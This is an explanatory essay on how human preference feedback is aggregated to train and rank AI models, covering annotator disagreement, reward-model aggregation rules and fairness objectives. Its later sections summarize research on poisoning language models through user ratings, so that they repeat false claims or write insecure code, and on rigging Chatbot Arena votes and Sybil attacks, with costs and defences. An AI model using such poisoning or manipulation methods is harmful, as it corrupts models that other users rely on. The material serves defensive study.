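In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half of the posts. For 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive. If disagreements were spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels, at most a third would be of this kind. The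 researchers think people draw the line between offense and hatred in different places.

Researchers trained three small classifiers to see whether keeping the disagreement in the training data would help. The first learned from majority labels and the second from the share of votes for each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 crowdworkers, and the researchers averaged these outputs to get a verdict. On posts with unanimous labels, the first two classifiers were 80% accurate and the third was 83% accurate. On disputed posts, the first two were 58% accurate and the third was 55% accurate.

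Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training can fix a contested label. But their test counts the majority label as correct even on disputed posts, so a classifier that learned the minority's view would score lower. The classifiers' confidence is more informative. When they were wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, average confidence was 71% for the first classifier, 65% for the second and 50% for the third. Training on individual votes made the classifier less confident where people disagreed, which is useful even if it doesn't raise accuracy.

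### How 30 people lose their vote on facts

Suppose 100 people judge the same pairs of answers. In half of the pairs, one answer is factually wrong, and everyone prefers the correct one. In the other half, the answers differ only in style, and 70 people always prefer the shorter answer while 30 always prefer the longer one.

If the Dawid-Skene algorithm starts from a majority vote, it labels the correct answer as better in every factual pair and the shorter answer as better in every style pair. The 70 users who prefer shorter answers match these labels every time. The 30 who prefer longer answers match them on half of the pairs, so their estimated accuracy is 50% and their log-odds weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Their votes no longer count on style or on facts, even though they were never wrong on facts. Further rounds change nothing, because the 70 now decide every label.

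The result doesn't require people to be perfect. If everyone picks the answer they would consider better only 90% of the time, the 30 match the labels on 90% of factual pairs and 10% of style pairs, which still averages 50%. The 70 get an accuracy of 90% and a weight of 2.20. How badly the 30 do depends on the mix of questions:

| Share of pairs about style | Estimated accuracy of the 30 | Weight of the 30 |
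| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 30% | −0.85 |

The weight in the last row is negative, so when one of the 30 picks the correct answer to a factual question, the algorithm counts that vote as evidence for the wrong answer.

With 100 voters, the remaining 70 can settle the facts without the other 30. Excluding the 30 does more harm on small panels. If three of the 70 and two of the 30 judge a factual pair, a majority of all five is wrong 0.9% of the time, while a majority of just the first three is wrong 2.8% of the time. The loss is greatest when users judge only their own conversations. Nobody else votes on the 30 people's prompts, so giving them a weight of zero removes all feedback about whatever they use the assistant for.

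Equal weights wouldn't give the 30 people the longer answers they want either. A reward model trained on a 70/30 split scores the shorter answer ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points higher. Under the training objective from the first section, reinforcement learning multiplies the assistant's initial odds of giving the shorter answer by e^(0.85/τ). If the odds start out even and τ is 0.1, the assistant ends up giving the shorter answer about 5,000 times as often as the longer one. Reliability weighting has the same problem, and it also loses the 30 people's votes on facts and the reward model's only evidence that anyone wanted a longer answer.

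Estimating reliability separately for each topic gives the 30 full weight on facts. On style, however, their estimated accuracy is 10% and their weight is −2.20, so each of their votes for a longer answer counts as a vote for a shorter one. A developer who estimates reliability by topic should therefore apply the weights only where a right answer exists. Dividing the ratings by topic also leaves less data for each estimate. Someone with 50 ratings spread evenly across ten topics has five per topic, too few to distinguish a careful user from one who clicks at random.

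### Telling disagreement from carelessness

Defenders of weighting can reply that much disagreement is just carelessness, and they have some evidence. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites research by Abercrombie and colleagues in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a direct attempt to separate errors from real variation. Four people judged whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. They explained every label, then checked their own explanations and one another's. An average of 1.50 different labels per item remained after people checked their own work, and 1.28 after their colleagues checked it, where 1 would mean full agreement. Some of the disagreement was therefore error, but some remained after all the checks. The colleagues' checks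 may also have removed honest minority readings. Colleagues alone rejected 92 of the 153 discarded "left open" labels, while the person who had chosen the label stood by it.

Most developers can't collect explanations from users, but three other tests are available. One is to ask the same person again. Let pᵢ be the chance that person i picks answer A from a certain pair, and let m be the average of pᵢ over everyone. Two random people choose differently with probability 2m(1 − m). One person choosing on two separate occasions gives different answers with an average probability of 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The difference between these two rates is

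disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = 2 × variance of pᵢ

If everyone had the same probability of giving a particular answer, people would contradict themselves as often as they contradicted each other. If two people disagree 42% of the time and one person changes their own answer 25% of the time, the remaining 17 percentage points come from stable differences between people.

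*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports a test of this kind. Six people rated some of the same images again after five months. Their new ratings correlated with their old ones at 0.788, while different people's ratings correlated at 0.673. People were far from consistent, but they agreed with themselves more than with others. However, a stable misconception would also produce this result.

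A second test is whether several people share a pattern of disagreement. In the example with imperfect voters, a developer who looks only at overall accuracy can't tell one of the 30 from a person who tosses a coin, because both have an estimated accuracy of 50%. But two of the 30 agree with each other on 82% of pairs, while two coin-tossers agree on 50%. The 30 also disagree with the majority mainly on style, whereas coin-tossers disagree with it on all kinds of pairs.

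Real data show such patterns, but they don't match demographic groups neatly. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traces disagreement mainly to stable personal tendencies and to annotators who consistently align with one another. *Who and What?* (2026) finds that variation may depend more on how individuals react to particular items than on annotators' characteristics alone. Xu and Jurgens report that race and political attitudes are linked to how people judge toxic language, but that demographic traits don't consistently explain differences on tasks such as judging whether two words are similar.

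A developer can instead form groups from the votes themselves. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, measured how often each pair of annotators agreed on the items both had labeled, then clustered the annotators by these rates. On one dataset in Nigerian Pidgin, this sorted 11 people into three groups. The researchers report that training on the groups' labels beat both majority voting and modeling each person separately across 40 datasets. But they scored the results against majority labels, so the gains don't show that the method serves minorities better. The clustering also works only where people have judged many of the same items.

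HateXplain allows a more specific check on carelessness, because crowdworkers also highlighted the words that justified their labels. For each pair of people, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted. On posts that split people between "hateful" and "offensive", this overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. If one person had misread the post, the overlap should have been lower when the labels differed. Some pairs highlighted the same words but chose different labels. This is good evidence that they had read the post, though not that they would choose the same label again a month later.

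The third test is a larger panel. Suppose a question has one right answer and each person has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. A panel of three will split two to one 27% of the time, so a single dissenter is weak evidence of real disagreement. A panel of 25 will have about 2 or 3 dissenters on such a question, but 7 or 8 on a question of taste that divides the population 70/30. The extra judgments are expensive, but a company could collect them on a few hundred pairs to learn which kinds of question divide people, without using large panels for all its training data.

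All three tests need records of which user made each choice. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) argues that researchers must separate error from variation before combining the labels. It also warns that some annotators supply too few labels for anyone to tell the two apart. One of its annotators supplied a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items.

### Does removing disputed pairs help?

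If disagreement were mostly carelessness, a reward model should learn better from pairs on which everyone agrees. Nie and colleagues tested this at Meta. Three raters independently judged each of a set of answer pairs from real conversations, choosing the more engaging answer. The researchers then trained reward models on three versions of these data and measured how often each model picked the answer that people had preferred:

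| Training data | Accuracy on pairs with one randomly chosen label | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 59.01% | 66.84% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.02% | 70.86% |
| All three labels for every pair | 58.94% | 70.59% |
| One randomly chosen label per pair | 60.18% | 70.96% |

Training only on unanimous pairs gave 70.86% accuracy on unanimous test pairs, while training on every pair with a single random label gave 70.96%, a negligible difference. A second type of reward model, which reads both answers together, gave a similar result, with 72.87% for unanimous pairs and 72.50% for random labels. The unanimous set contained fewer pairs, so each pair was probably more informative on average, but discarding the rest brought no overall gain. It also required more labeling, because finding the unanimous pairs took three judgments of every pair.

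The likely reason is that random mistakes shrink the gap between two answers' scores without reversing their order. This is a reason not to filter by agreement, but it doesn't show that the disputed pairs contained useful information about minority views. The clearest improvements appeared on unanimous test pairs, which have no minority view. Nie and colleagues also warn that engagement is a subjective goal and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

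### What pooled training does to hidden differences

A reward model's input includes the prompt and the answers but usually nothing about the person who chose between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the choice but isn't in the model's input. It includes the user's income, their reason for asking and the standard they judge by.

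They prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

Borda count of A = average, over all possible answers B, of the share of people who prefer A to B

The Borda count can rank answers differently from a majority vote. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A wins 55% of its comparisons. B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, an average of 72.5%. B therefore has the highest Borda count, and the reward model scores it highest. Without C in the data, A would have come first. A company's choice of which answers to compare can therefore decide whose favorite answer scores highest, even when no user changes their mind.

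The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of them would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If mentioning it takes 1 point of benefit from each of the 80% with high incomes and gives 20 points to each of the other 20%, the average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But mentioning the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to leave it out. Reweighting by reliability would not fix this, since every user reported their preference correctly. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much.

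### Reward models that predict a spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should give each answer a range of scores in place of a single number. In one version, it predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve like σ(z) in the Bradley-Terry model. A large standard deviation marks an answer that people judge very differently.

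They tested the idea on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The models had no information about which standard applied to which pair. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around an assistant's safeguards. Another version of the new model predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. Its rate was 32.1% when the researchers ranked answers by their average score, and 13.4% when they ranked them by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores. With the second ranking, accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

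Ranking by the bottom of the range is a sensible precaution when one of the hidden standards is safety. On questions of taste or need, it favors answers that nobody strongly dislikes. This ranking would still leave out the Pell Grant, because mentioning it slightly annoys most customers.

These models also have trouble finding real disagreement. Zhang and colleagues measured how well models rank disputed pairs as more disputed than agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49. The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but it predicted raters' choices with only 53% and 57% accuracy, compared with 66% and 68% for ordinary models. Zhang and colleagues' own version, which also learned from ties and from how strongly raters preferred an answer, scored 0.62 and 0.58 with no loss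 of accuracy. However, training it requires several detailed judgments per pair, and it still often misses disputes.

Single votes can also teach a model how opinion divides. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues have an AI judge state the share p of people who would prefer answer B. If y is 1 when the one available vote is for B and 0 otherwise, the judge's reward is 1 − (p − y)². When the true share is q, the average reward is

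1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q)

This is highest when p equals q, so the judge does best by stating the true share, even though each pair has only one vote. That suits user feedback, although the votes in the experiment came from an AI, not people.

Once a model has identified a disputed question, the developer still has to decide how the assistant should respond. It could ask the user what they want or cover several interpretations. Automatic evaluation can discourage asking for clarification. On prompts that left out necessary details, Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers covering several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked for clarification.

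### Separate estimates for separate groups

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes the assumption that causes the problem in the 70/30 example by giving each item a separate true label for each group. The model also gives each person a probability of reporting their own group's label, and treats any other vote as noise. It would therefore rate the 30 people as fully reliable, because they always vote as their group does.

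The researchers tested this on 150 simulated annotators, 80% of them in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. As the groups disagreed on more items, methods that assume each item has one correct label recovered fewer of the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's reliability had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one correct label per item.

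NUTMEG's main drawback is the number of labels it needs. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's views. At 10%, it needed more than 15. Five randomly chosen annotators have a 59% chance of including nobody from a group that small. On real data, NUTMEG improved predictions of how polite people would find a text but made no significant difference for offensiveness. It also requires data on which group each annotator belongs to. Because it treats disagreement within a group as error, the views of a smaller minority inside that group would still be lost.

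Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022. As Xu and Jurgens describe it, the model predicts each annotator's vote from the content and the annotator's past labels and demographic traits, rather than assigning each group a fixed verdict. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, such as half women or a third from the group that a post insults, and the model predicts that jury's verdict. This makes it explicit whose views count, and the developer can change the jury without collecting new labels.

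Jury learning requires a great deal of personal data. Belay and colleagues list gender, race, education, politics, age, parental status and religiosity among the traits it uses. A company would need good reasons to collect these from users who only wanted to rate an answer. It would also have to justify its choice of jury, which is a political decision that reliability estimates cannot settle.

### Protecting the group that fares worst

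A max-min objective trains the assistant to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst:

choose the assistant π that maximizes the smallest of the groups' average rewards

Suppose answer A is worth 0.9 to the 70 people and 0.2 to the 30, while answer B is worth 0.6 and 0.5. Averaging over everyone gives 0.69 for A and 0.57 for B, so ordinary training would favor A. The max-min objective favors B, because its lowest group value is 0.5 and A's is 0.2. Chakraborty and colleagues applied this idea to RLHF in 2024 and called it MaxMin-RLHF.

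The 70 people each lose 0.3 as a result, and they would lose the same amount if the other group had three members instead of 30. The method also needs the groups' scores to be comparable. A group that rates everything low will always look worst served and therefore control the outcome, which gives people a reason to exaggerate their complaints. Chua and colleagues add that such methods can still lead the assistant to give everyone the same answer to a prompt, though that answer may be a fairer compromise.

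### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, takes a different approach. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which ones everyone sees. In its basic form, the algorithm predicts user u's rating of note n as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the user is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The product fᵤ · fₙ measures how well the user's viewpoint matches the note's. The algorithm infers these viewpoints only from who rates which notes highly, and in practice the main division is often political. It shows a note widely only if iₙ is high enough. It also penalizes large values of iₙ more than large values of f, so it attributes a note's popularity to shared viewpoint where it can.

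Suppose, ignoring μ and iᵤ for simplicity, that the 70 people have a viewpoint of 1 and the 30 have a viewpoint of −1. All of the 70 approve of one note and none of the 30 do. Its average rating is 0.7, but its iₙ is 0.5, because iₙ + fₙ must equal 1 and iₙ − fₙ must equal 0. In each group, 60% approve of a second note. Its average rating is 0.6, but its iₙ is also 0.6, so it ranks higher than the first.

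In the earlier example, this method would keep all 100 votes on facts. Correct answers would score 1 and wrong ones 0. Shorter and longer answers would both score 0.5, so neither style would rank higher. A developer could use the method to find answers that are good by almost everyone's standards, and let each user choose the features people disagree about, such as length.

However, an answer earns no credit under this method for serving a minority with distinct needs, since nobody else would approve of it. The method also finds viewpoints only if many people rate the same items, which is easier to arrange for public posts on X than for private conversations with an assistant.

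## Heavy users and deliberate manipulation

A person's influence on an assistant depends on how much feedback they give as well as how good it is. Suppose five users rate 100 answers each and another 95 users rate two each. If every rating has equal weight, the five users account for 72% of the training data (500 of 690 ratings). They can skew the assistant without intending to. If they happen to be programmers who like short answers, the assistant will learn to give short answers to everyone.

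A developer can limit heavy users' influence by capping the total weight of each user's labels. With a cap of 10, the five heavy users account for 50 out of 240, or 21%. Giving every user the same total weight reduces their share to 5%, with each label from a heavy user weighted at 1/100 and each label from a light user at 1/2.

Unequal weights have a price, because they reduce the effective sample size. This is the number of equally weighted labels that would give an equally precise average:

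n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

With equal weight per user, the effective sample size is 100² / 47.55 = 210, so the developer's 690 labels give an estimate only as precise as one from 210 equally weighted labels. With the cap, the effective sample size is 295 if the developer keeps every label and gives those of heavy users a weight of 0.1, but only 240 if the developer throws away 90 of each heavy user's 100 labels.

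These figures treat every label as a separate piece of evidence, but labels from one person often resemble each other because they reflect the same tastes. If any two labels from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / (Σwᵢ² + ρ · Σwᵢwⱼ)

where the last sum covers every label i and every other label j from the same user.

| Weighting | Share of the five heavy users | n_eff if ρ = 0 | n_eff if ρ = 0.1 |
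| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every label equal | 72% | 690 | 84 |
| Cap of 10 per user | 21% | 295 | 219 |
| Every user equal | 5% | 210 | 189 |

With a correlation of 0.1, equal label weights become the least precise choice, because most of the data repeats the tastes of five people. The cap does better than equal weights once the correlation exceeds about 0.02. A cap may therefore do no harm if the target is what users in general prefer, but it discards good evidence if the target is factual correctness and people's mistakes on different questions are close to independent.

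### How concentrated real feedback is

Companies rarely publish how their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are spread across users, so better figures come from Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of them. That works out to about 70 votes each, compared with 2.5 for everyone else. In the smaller set of Arena votes used for *am-ELO*, 42 of the 13,000 internet addresses cast 13% of the votes. Addresses don't correspond exactly to people, because an office full of occasional voters can look like one heavy voter, and someone who votes both at home and at work can look like two people.

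In any given month, people who had already voted at least ten times rejected both answers 2.56 percentage points more often than newer voters did, compared with an overall rate of about 17%. The study's main result was that voters became harsher towards unchanged models, with the share of "both are bad" votes rising by 1.71 points a month. Leaving out the heaviest 1% of voters barely changed that increase, lowering it to 1.65 points.

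The increase was slightly larger, at 1.90 points a month, when Chen and colleagues compared voters only with their own earlier votes, so a change in who voted can't explain it. Among people who did pick a winner, the stronger model won as often in August 2024 as in January. What a thumbs-down means may therefore change within a year, even for the same person, while the meaning of a choice between two answers is more stable. A developer who pools ratings from different periods can correct for this by measuring how ratings of unchanged models shift over time. In the Arena data, such a correction cut the average trend for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

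### Correcting for who responds

People also differ in how often they rate their conversations. Suppose one user has 1,000 conversations and rates 2% of them, while another has 40 and rates half. Each gives 20 ratings, so a cap on ratings per user affects them equally. But each rating represents 50 conversations for the first user and two for the second.

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by weighting each rating by 1/p, where p is the probability that the conversation gets rated. The first user's ratings get a weight of 50 and the second's get a weight of 2. This is right for estimating what happens in the average conversation, but it makes an estimate for the average user worse, because the first user now has 96% of the weight.

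Weighting each rating by 1/p, where p is the probability that a user leaves a rating, works well when p depends on something the developer can see, such as the user, the country or the topic. It is much harder to apply when p depends on the user's opinion of the conversation. Suppose 800 of 1,000 conversations satisfy the user and 200 don't, and users rate 1% of the satisfying conversations and 5% of the others. The developer receives 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 44%. Weights of 100 and 20 would restore the true rate of 80%, but the developer can't calculate them from the ratings alone. It would have to ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied and get most of them to answer.

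*Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), which applies the method to recommender systems, shows that estimates of p needn't be exact, only better than assuming that everyone is equally likely to respond. It also finds that overestimating the smallest probabilities can help. A rating with a p of 0.1%, about as rare as a heart on Meta AI, gets a weight of 1,000, and a few such ratings can dominate the result. Treating every p below 1% as 1% limits the weight to 100. This makes the correction incomplete, but the result depends less on a few ratings.

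Weighting cannot represent a group of users who never give feedback, because their response probability p is zero and there are no ratings to weight.

### Feedback meant to change the model

Some people may give feedback to change what the assistant tells others, which researchers call poisoning. In *FDI*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) warned that attackers could manipulate coding assistants this way and found existing defenses ineffective.

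In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker could achieve with an ordinary user's access, writing prompts and rating the answers but not editing them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated feedback using KTO. When 10% of 2,000 examples were hostile, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal on 51% to 65% of test questions, up from 5%, depending on the version of the attack.

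The test offered the model two statements, so choosing at random would give about 50%. At 51%, the feedback had removed the model's preference for the truth but created little preference for the falsehood. At 65%, the model had begun to favor the falsehood.

A second experiment, on false financial news, suggests that a large amount of honest feedback doesn't necessarily protect a model. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false statement 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any hostile feedback. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of hostile examples matters more than their share. They suggest that ordinary feedback doesn't counteract the hostile examples because it is mostly about other things.

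The effects were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Its factual answers didn't change in tests with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were hostile. With 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of its answers. Code was more vulnerable. With only 200 hostile examples out of 2,000, the model wrote an insecure line in 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favor a habit it already has than to replace something it knows.

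Training with DPO also weakened the attack, with reported figures of 11% for the two-statement test and 5% for free answers. The researchers call this comparable to KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 51% to 65%. These experiments show that ratings can change more than an assistant's style, but they don't show how easily someone could change a commercial assistant, because all the models were small and companies filter user feedback and combine it with other signals.

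### Rigged votes on public rankings

Chatbot Arena has published many of its votes, so researchers can study manipulation more closely there by adding simulated hostile votes to the real ones and recalculating the ranking, without affecting the live site. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes simulations with 1.7 million votes, in which the attacker could usually tell which answers came from the target model. Moving a model up or down one place within the top five took fewer than 1,000 hostile votes in six of the eight possible cases, and 3,125 in the hardest. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had received fewer votes. The operators of Chatbot Arena said at the time that they knew of no real attempts.

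Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can change a model's rank even by voting between two other models, because the Bradley-Terry model estimates all the scores together. By rigging these votes as well, they could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes.

A change in rank can reflect a very small difference in scores. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), removing 0.003% of the votes can change the top of a ranking. This can happen without any cheating, because a tiny change in the data can reverse the order of models with almost equal scores. The same small change in a reward model's scores would probably have little effect on an assistant.

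*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested larger manipulations on about 100,000 votes. Rigged votes equal to about 10% of the total raised some models by up to 20 places, and less than 2% was enough to gain two or three places. The number of rigged votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so honest votes do dilute rigged ones in a ranking.

This seems to contradict Hillel and colleagues' conclusion that dilution hardly helps. The findings probably differ because honest voters on a ranking keep judging the models that the attacker targets, whereas few people rate an assistant's answers about an obscure subject. If so, an attacker would need a certain share of all feedback to change how an assistant handles common requests, but a fixed number of ratings might be enough to change what it says about something rare.

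One of the manipulations that Fleisig and colleagues tested requires no dishonest votes. The attacker asks only questions that suit the favored model, such as questions in a language it handles unusually well, and then votes for the better answer. This raised models by up to 15 places in the ranking. It raised one model by 45 places when combined with adding extra models to the ranking, which users of an assistant can't do.

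Reliability scores don't protect against this, because every vote is correct and the distortion comes from the choice of questions. Ordinary users can cause it too, for example when one profession rates far more answers than others. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by subject or language and giving each group equal weight. This has the same drawback as equal weight per user, since a few votes in a small group would count for a lot. It could even help an attacker who focuses on a group where few others vote.

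### When exaggeration pays

A person can also distort the result by overstating a sincere preference. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can get an outcome they like better by misreporting what they want, whatever other people do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing methods for combining different people's preferences aren't strategyproof.

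The simplest example has two people and two answers. The first person values only detail and the second only warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. A method that adds up people's benefits chooses A, because A's total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B's is 0.75.

Now the first person pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, by voting against warm answers, which they don't mind. A appears to be worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to them, and its total falls to 0.5. B's total is still 0.75, so B wins. The first person's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second person's falls from 0.5 to 0.

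The same lie can also manipulate the max-min objective, which protects whoever fares worst. Suppose the second person gives detail and warmth a weight of ½ each. A is then worth 0.5 to both people, while B is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second, so the method should choose A. If the first person claims that A is worth nothing to them, they appear to fare worst under A, and the method chooses B.

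In the worst case, one person can ruin the result for everyone else. Suppose ten people each gain 1 point from option A and nothing from option B, while an eleventh gains 0.01 from B and nothing from A. If the method accepts values up to 20, the eleventh can claim that B is worth 20 points. B then wins by 20 to 10, and the real total benefit falls from 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss can be almost as large as the scale allows.

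This worst case applies to methods that estimate each person's values separately and then add them up. A standard reward model pools everyone's votes, which limits what one person can do, but groups can still gain by voting insincerely. In the earlier Borda count example, 55% of people ranked three answers A, B, C and 45% ranked them B, C, A, and B won. If the 55% pretend to prefer C, their least favorite, to B, then their favorite, A, wins with 55%, ahead of C with 50% and B with 45%.

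### A rule based on the median

Strategyproof methods can fall far short of the best possible total benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method for k people achieves at most 1/k of that benefit, or 1% for 100 people.

The proof builds on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under this theorem, if nobody can gain by lying, a voting rule must either always follow one fixed person or choose only between two fixed options. Following one person gives a bad result if their favorite is worth 1 point to them and nothing to everyone else, while their second choice is worth almost 1 point to everybody. Limiting the choice to two options gives a bad result if both are poor.

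To get around this, the researchers accept a weaker guarantee and also assume that the assistant can vary each feature of its answers, such as detail or warmth, independently of the others. Their method first uses each person's votes to estimate how much they value each feature, with a margin of error. It then takes the median of these estimates for each feature. Finally, it chooses the assistant that does best under the least favorable values within the margins of error.

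Using the median makes exaggeration pointless. Suppose five people value detail at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Both the average and the median are 0.3. If the last person claims a value of 10, the average rises to 2.2 but the median stays at 0.3. That person can move the median only by claiming a value below 0.3, which would lower it when they want it higher.

Because the method has to estimate people's values from a limited number of votes, a small incentive to misreport remains. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most a person can gain is

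κ · √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each person makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons leave some possible behaviors of the assistant untested. The loss compared with the best possible assistant is at most about

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n) · (a similar measure of coverage)

The second term shows why the method is hard to use with product feedback. For k · √(d/n) to fall below 1, each person must make more than k²d comparisons. With 100 people and 10 features, that is more than 100,000 each. The formula is an upper limit, so the method might work with far fewer, but the formula gives no useful guarantee for users who rate only two answers.

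The median also ignores how much people care. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant brought an average gain of 3.2 points, but 80% of applicants lost 1 point each, so the median is a loss and the method would leave the grant out. More people and more votes wouldn't change this. The proof that the method approaches the best possible result relies on the median approaching the average as the group grows. That happens when opinions are balanced around the middle, but not when they are as lopsided as they are here.

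### Gaming a reliability score

Weighting people by reliability gives a manipulator a reason to earn trust first. Suppose someone who is right 90% of the time when they try rates 90 answers honestly, then votes for the wrong answer on 10 questions they care about. Their overall accuracy is 81%, which gives them a log-odds weight of 1.45, compared with 0.41 for an honest user who is right 60% of the time. Each of the manipulator's 10 wrong votes therefore counts about three and a half times as much as a vote from the honest user, whereas equal weighting would count them the same.

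An attacker who earns trust by giving nine honest labels for every hostile one must give 1,800 honest labels to place 200 hostile ones, and the honest labels help the developer. If a cap limits each account to 10 labels, the attacker needs 200 accounts, compared with 20 if every label were hostile. A developer can reduce the benefit of accumulated trust by limiting how far anyone's weight can exceed the average, and by scoring reliability separately for each subject where there is enough data.

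Using many accounts to manipulate a system is called a Sybil attack. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) traces the problem to a system's inability to verify who is behind each identity, and gives majority voting as a typical target. Suppose ten honest people, each right 70% of the time, judge the same pairs as five fake accounts that always vote together and choose the wrong answer half the time. A simple majority of the 15 is wrong on 31% of pairs. Models that infer reliability from agreement can make the attack more damaging.

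If the Dawid-Skene algorithm starts from these majority votes, the fake accounts match them 81% of the time and the honest people only 63%. Under the simplified version with one accuracy per person, the five fake accounts then have a combined weight of 7.2, compared with 5.5 for all ten honest people. From then on, the attacker decides every label with only a third of the accounts, even when every honest person disagrees, and half the labels are wrong. Scoring people by their agreement with a model has the same problem if the model is also trained on the hostile labels, as happened with the gaslight trolls in SafetyMix.

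One response is to treat accounts that agree suspiciously often as a single voter. This would stop the five fake accounts, but it could also merge the votes of honest people who share an unusual taste. The developer would need other evidence, such as matching creation dates, before concluding that one person controls the accounts.

Limiting the influence of heavy users makes extra accounts more valuable to an attacker. Suppose an attacker adds 20 new accounts with one label each to the 100 users from the first example. If all labels count equally, the attacker's labels have 2.8% of the total weight. That share rises to 7.7% with a cap of 10 labels per user, and to 17% with equal weight per user. A developer that sets stricter limits on heavy users therefore has a greater need to know that each account belongs to a different person.

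### How far the defenses help

Most defenses work by making manipulation more expensive. The 2025 simulations of attacks on Chatbot Arena came with a simple formula for the cost:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ · (price of an account) + N · (price of an action) + fixed preparation

Here N is the number of actions the attack needs, m is the number each account may take, and the brackets mean rounding up. Without defenses, only the preparation costs much, and the researchers estimated it at $440. A cap lowers m, and an identity check raises the price of an account. Halving the cap adds about as much to the attacker's costs as doubling that price. Rejecting repeated prompts raises the price of each action, by an estimated $2.20 on Chatbot Arena.

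Identity checks range from an email address to a phone number. The researchers warn that people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous, so a stricter check can worsen response bias. An assistant company could also trust paying subscribers more, since their accounts cost more to fake, but that would favor the opinions of people who can afford a subscription.

Anomaly detection looks for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. In the same simulations, it caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target model didn't appear. It failed against attackers who followed the public ranking on those votes, because their votes looked like those of ordinary users. The researchers could detect these attackers by publishing a slightly false ranking for them to follow, but this made the ranking less accurate for everyone.

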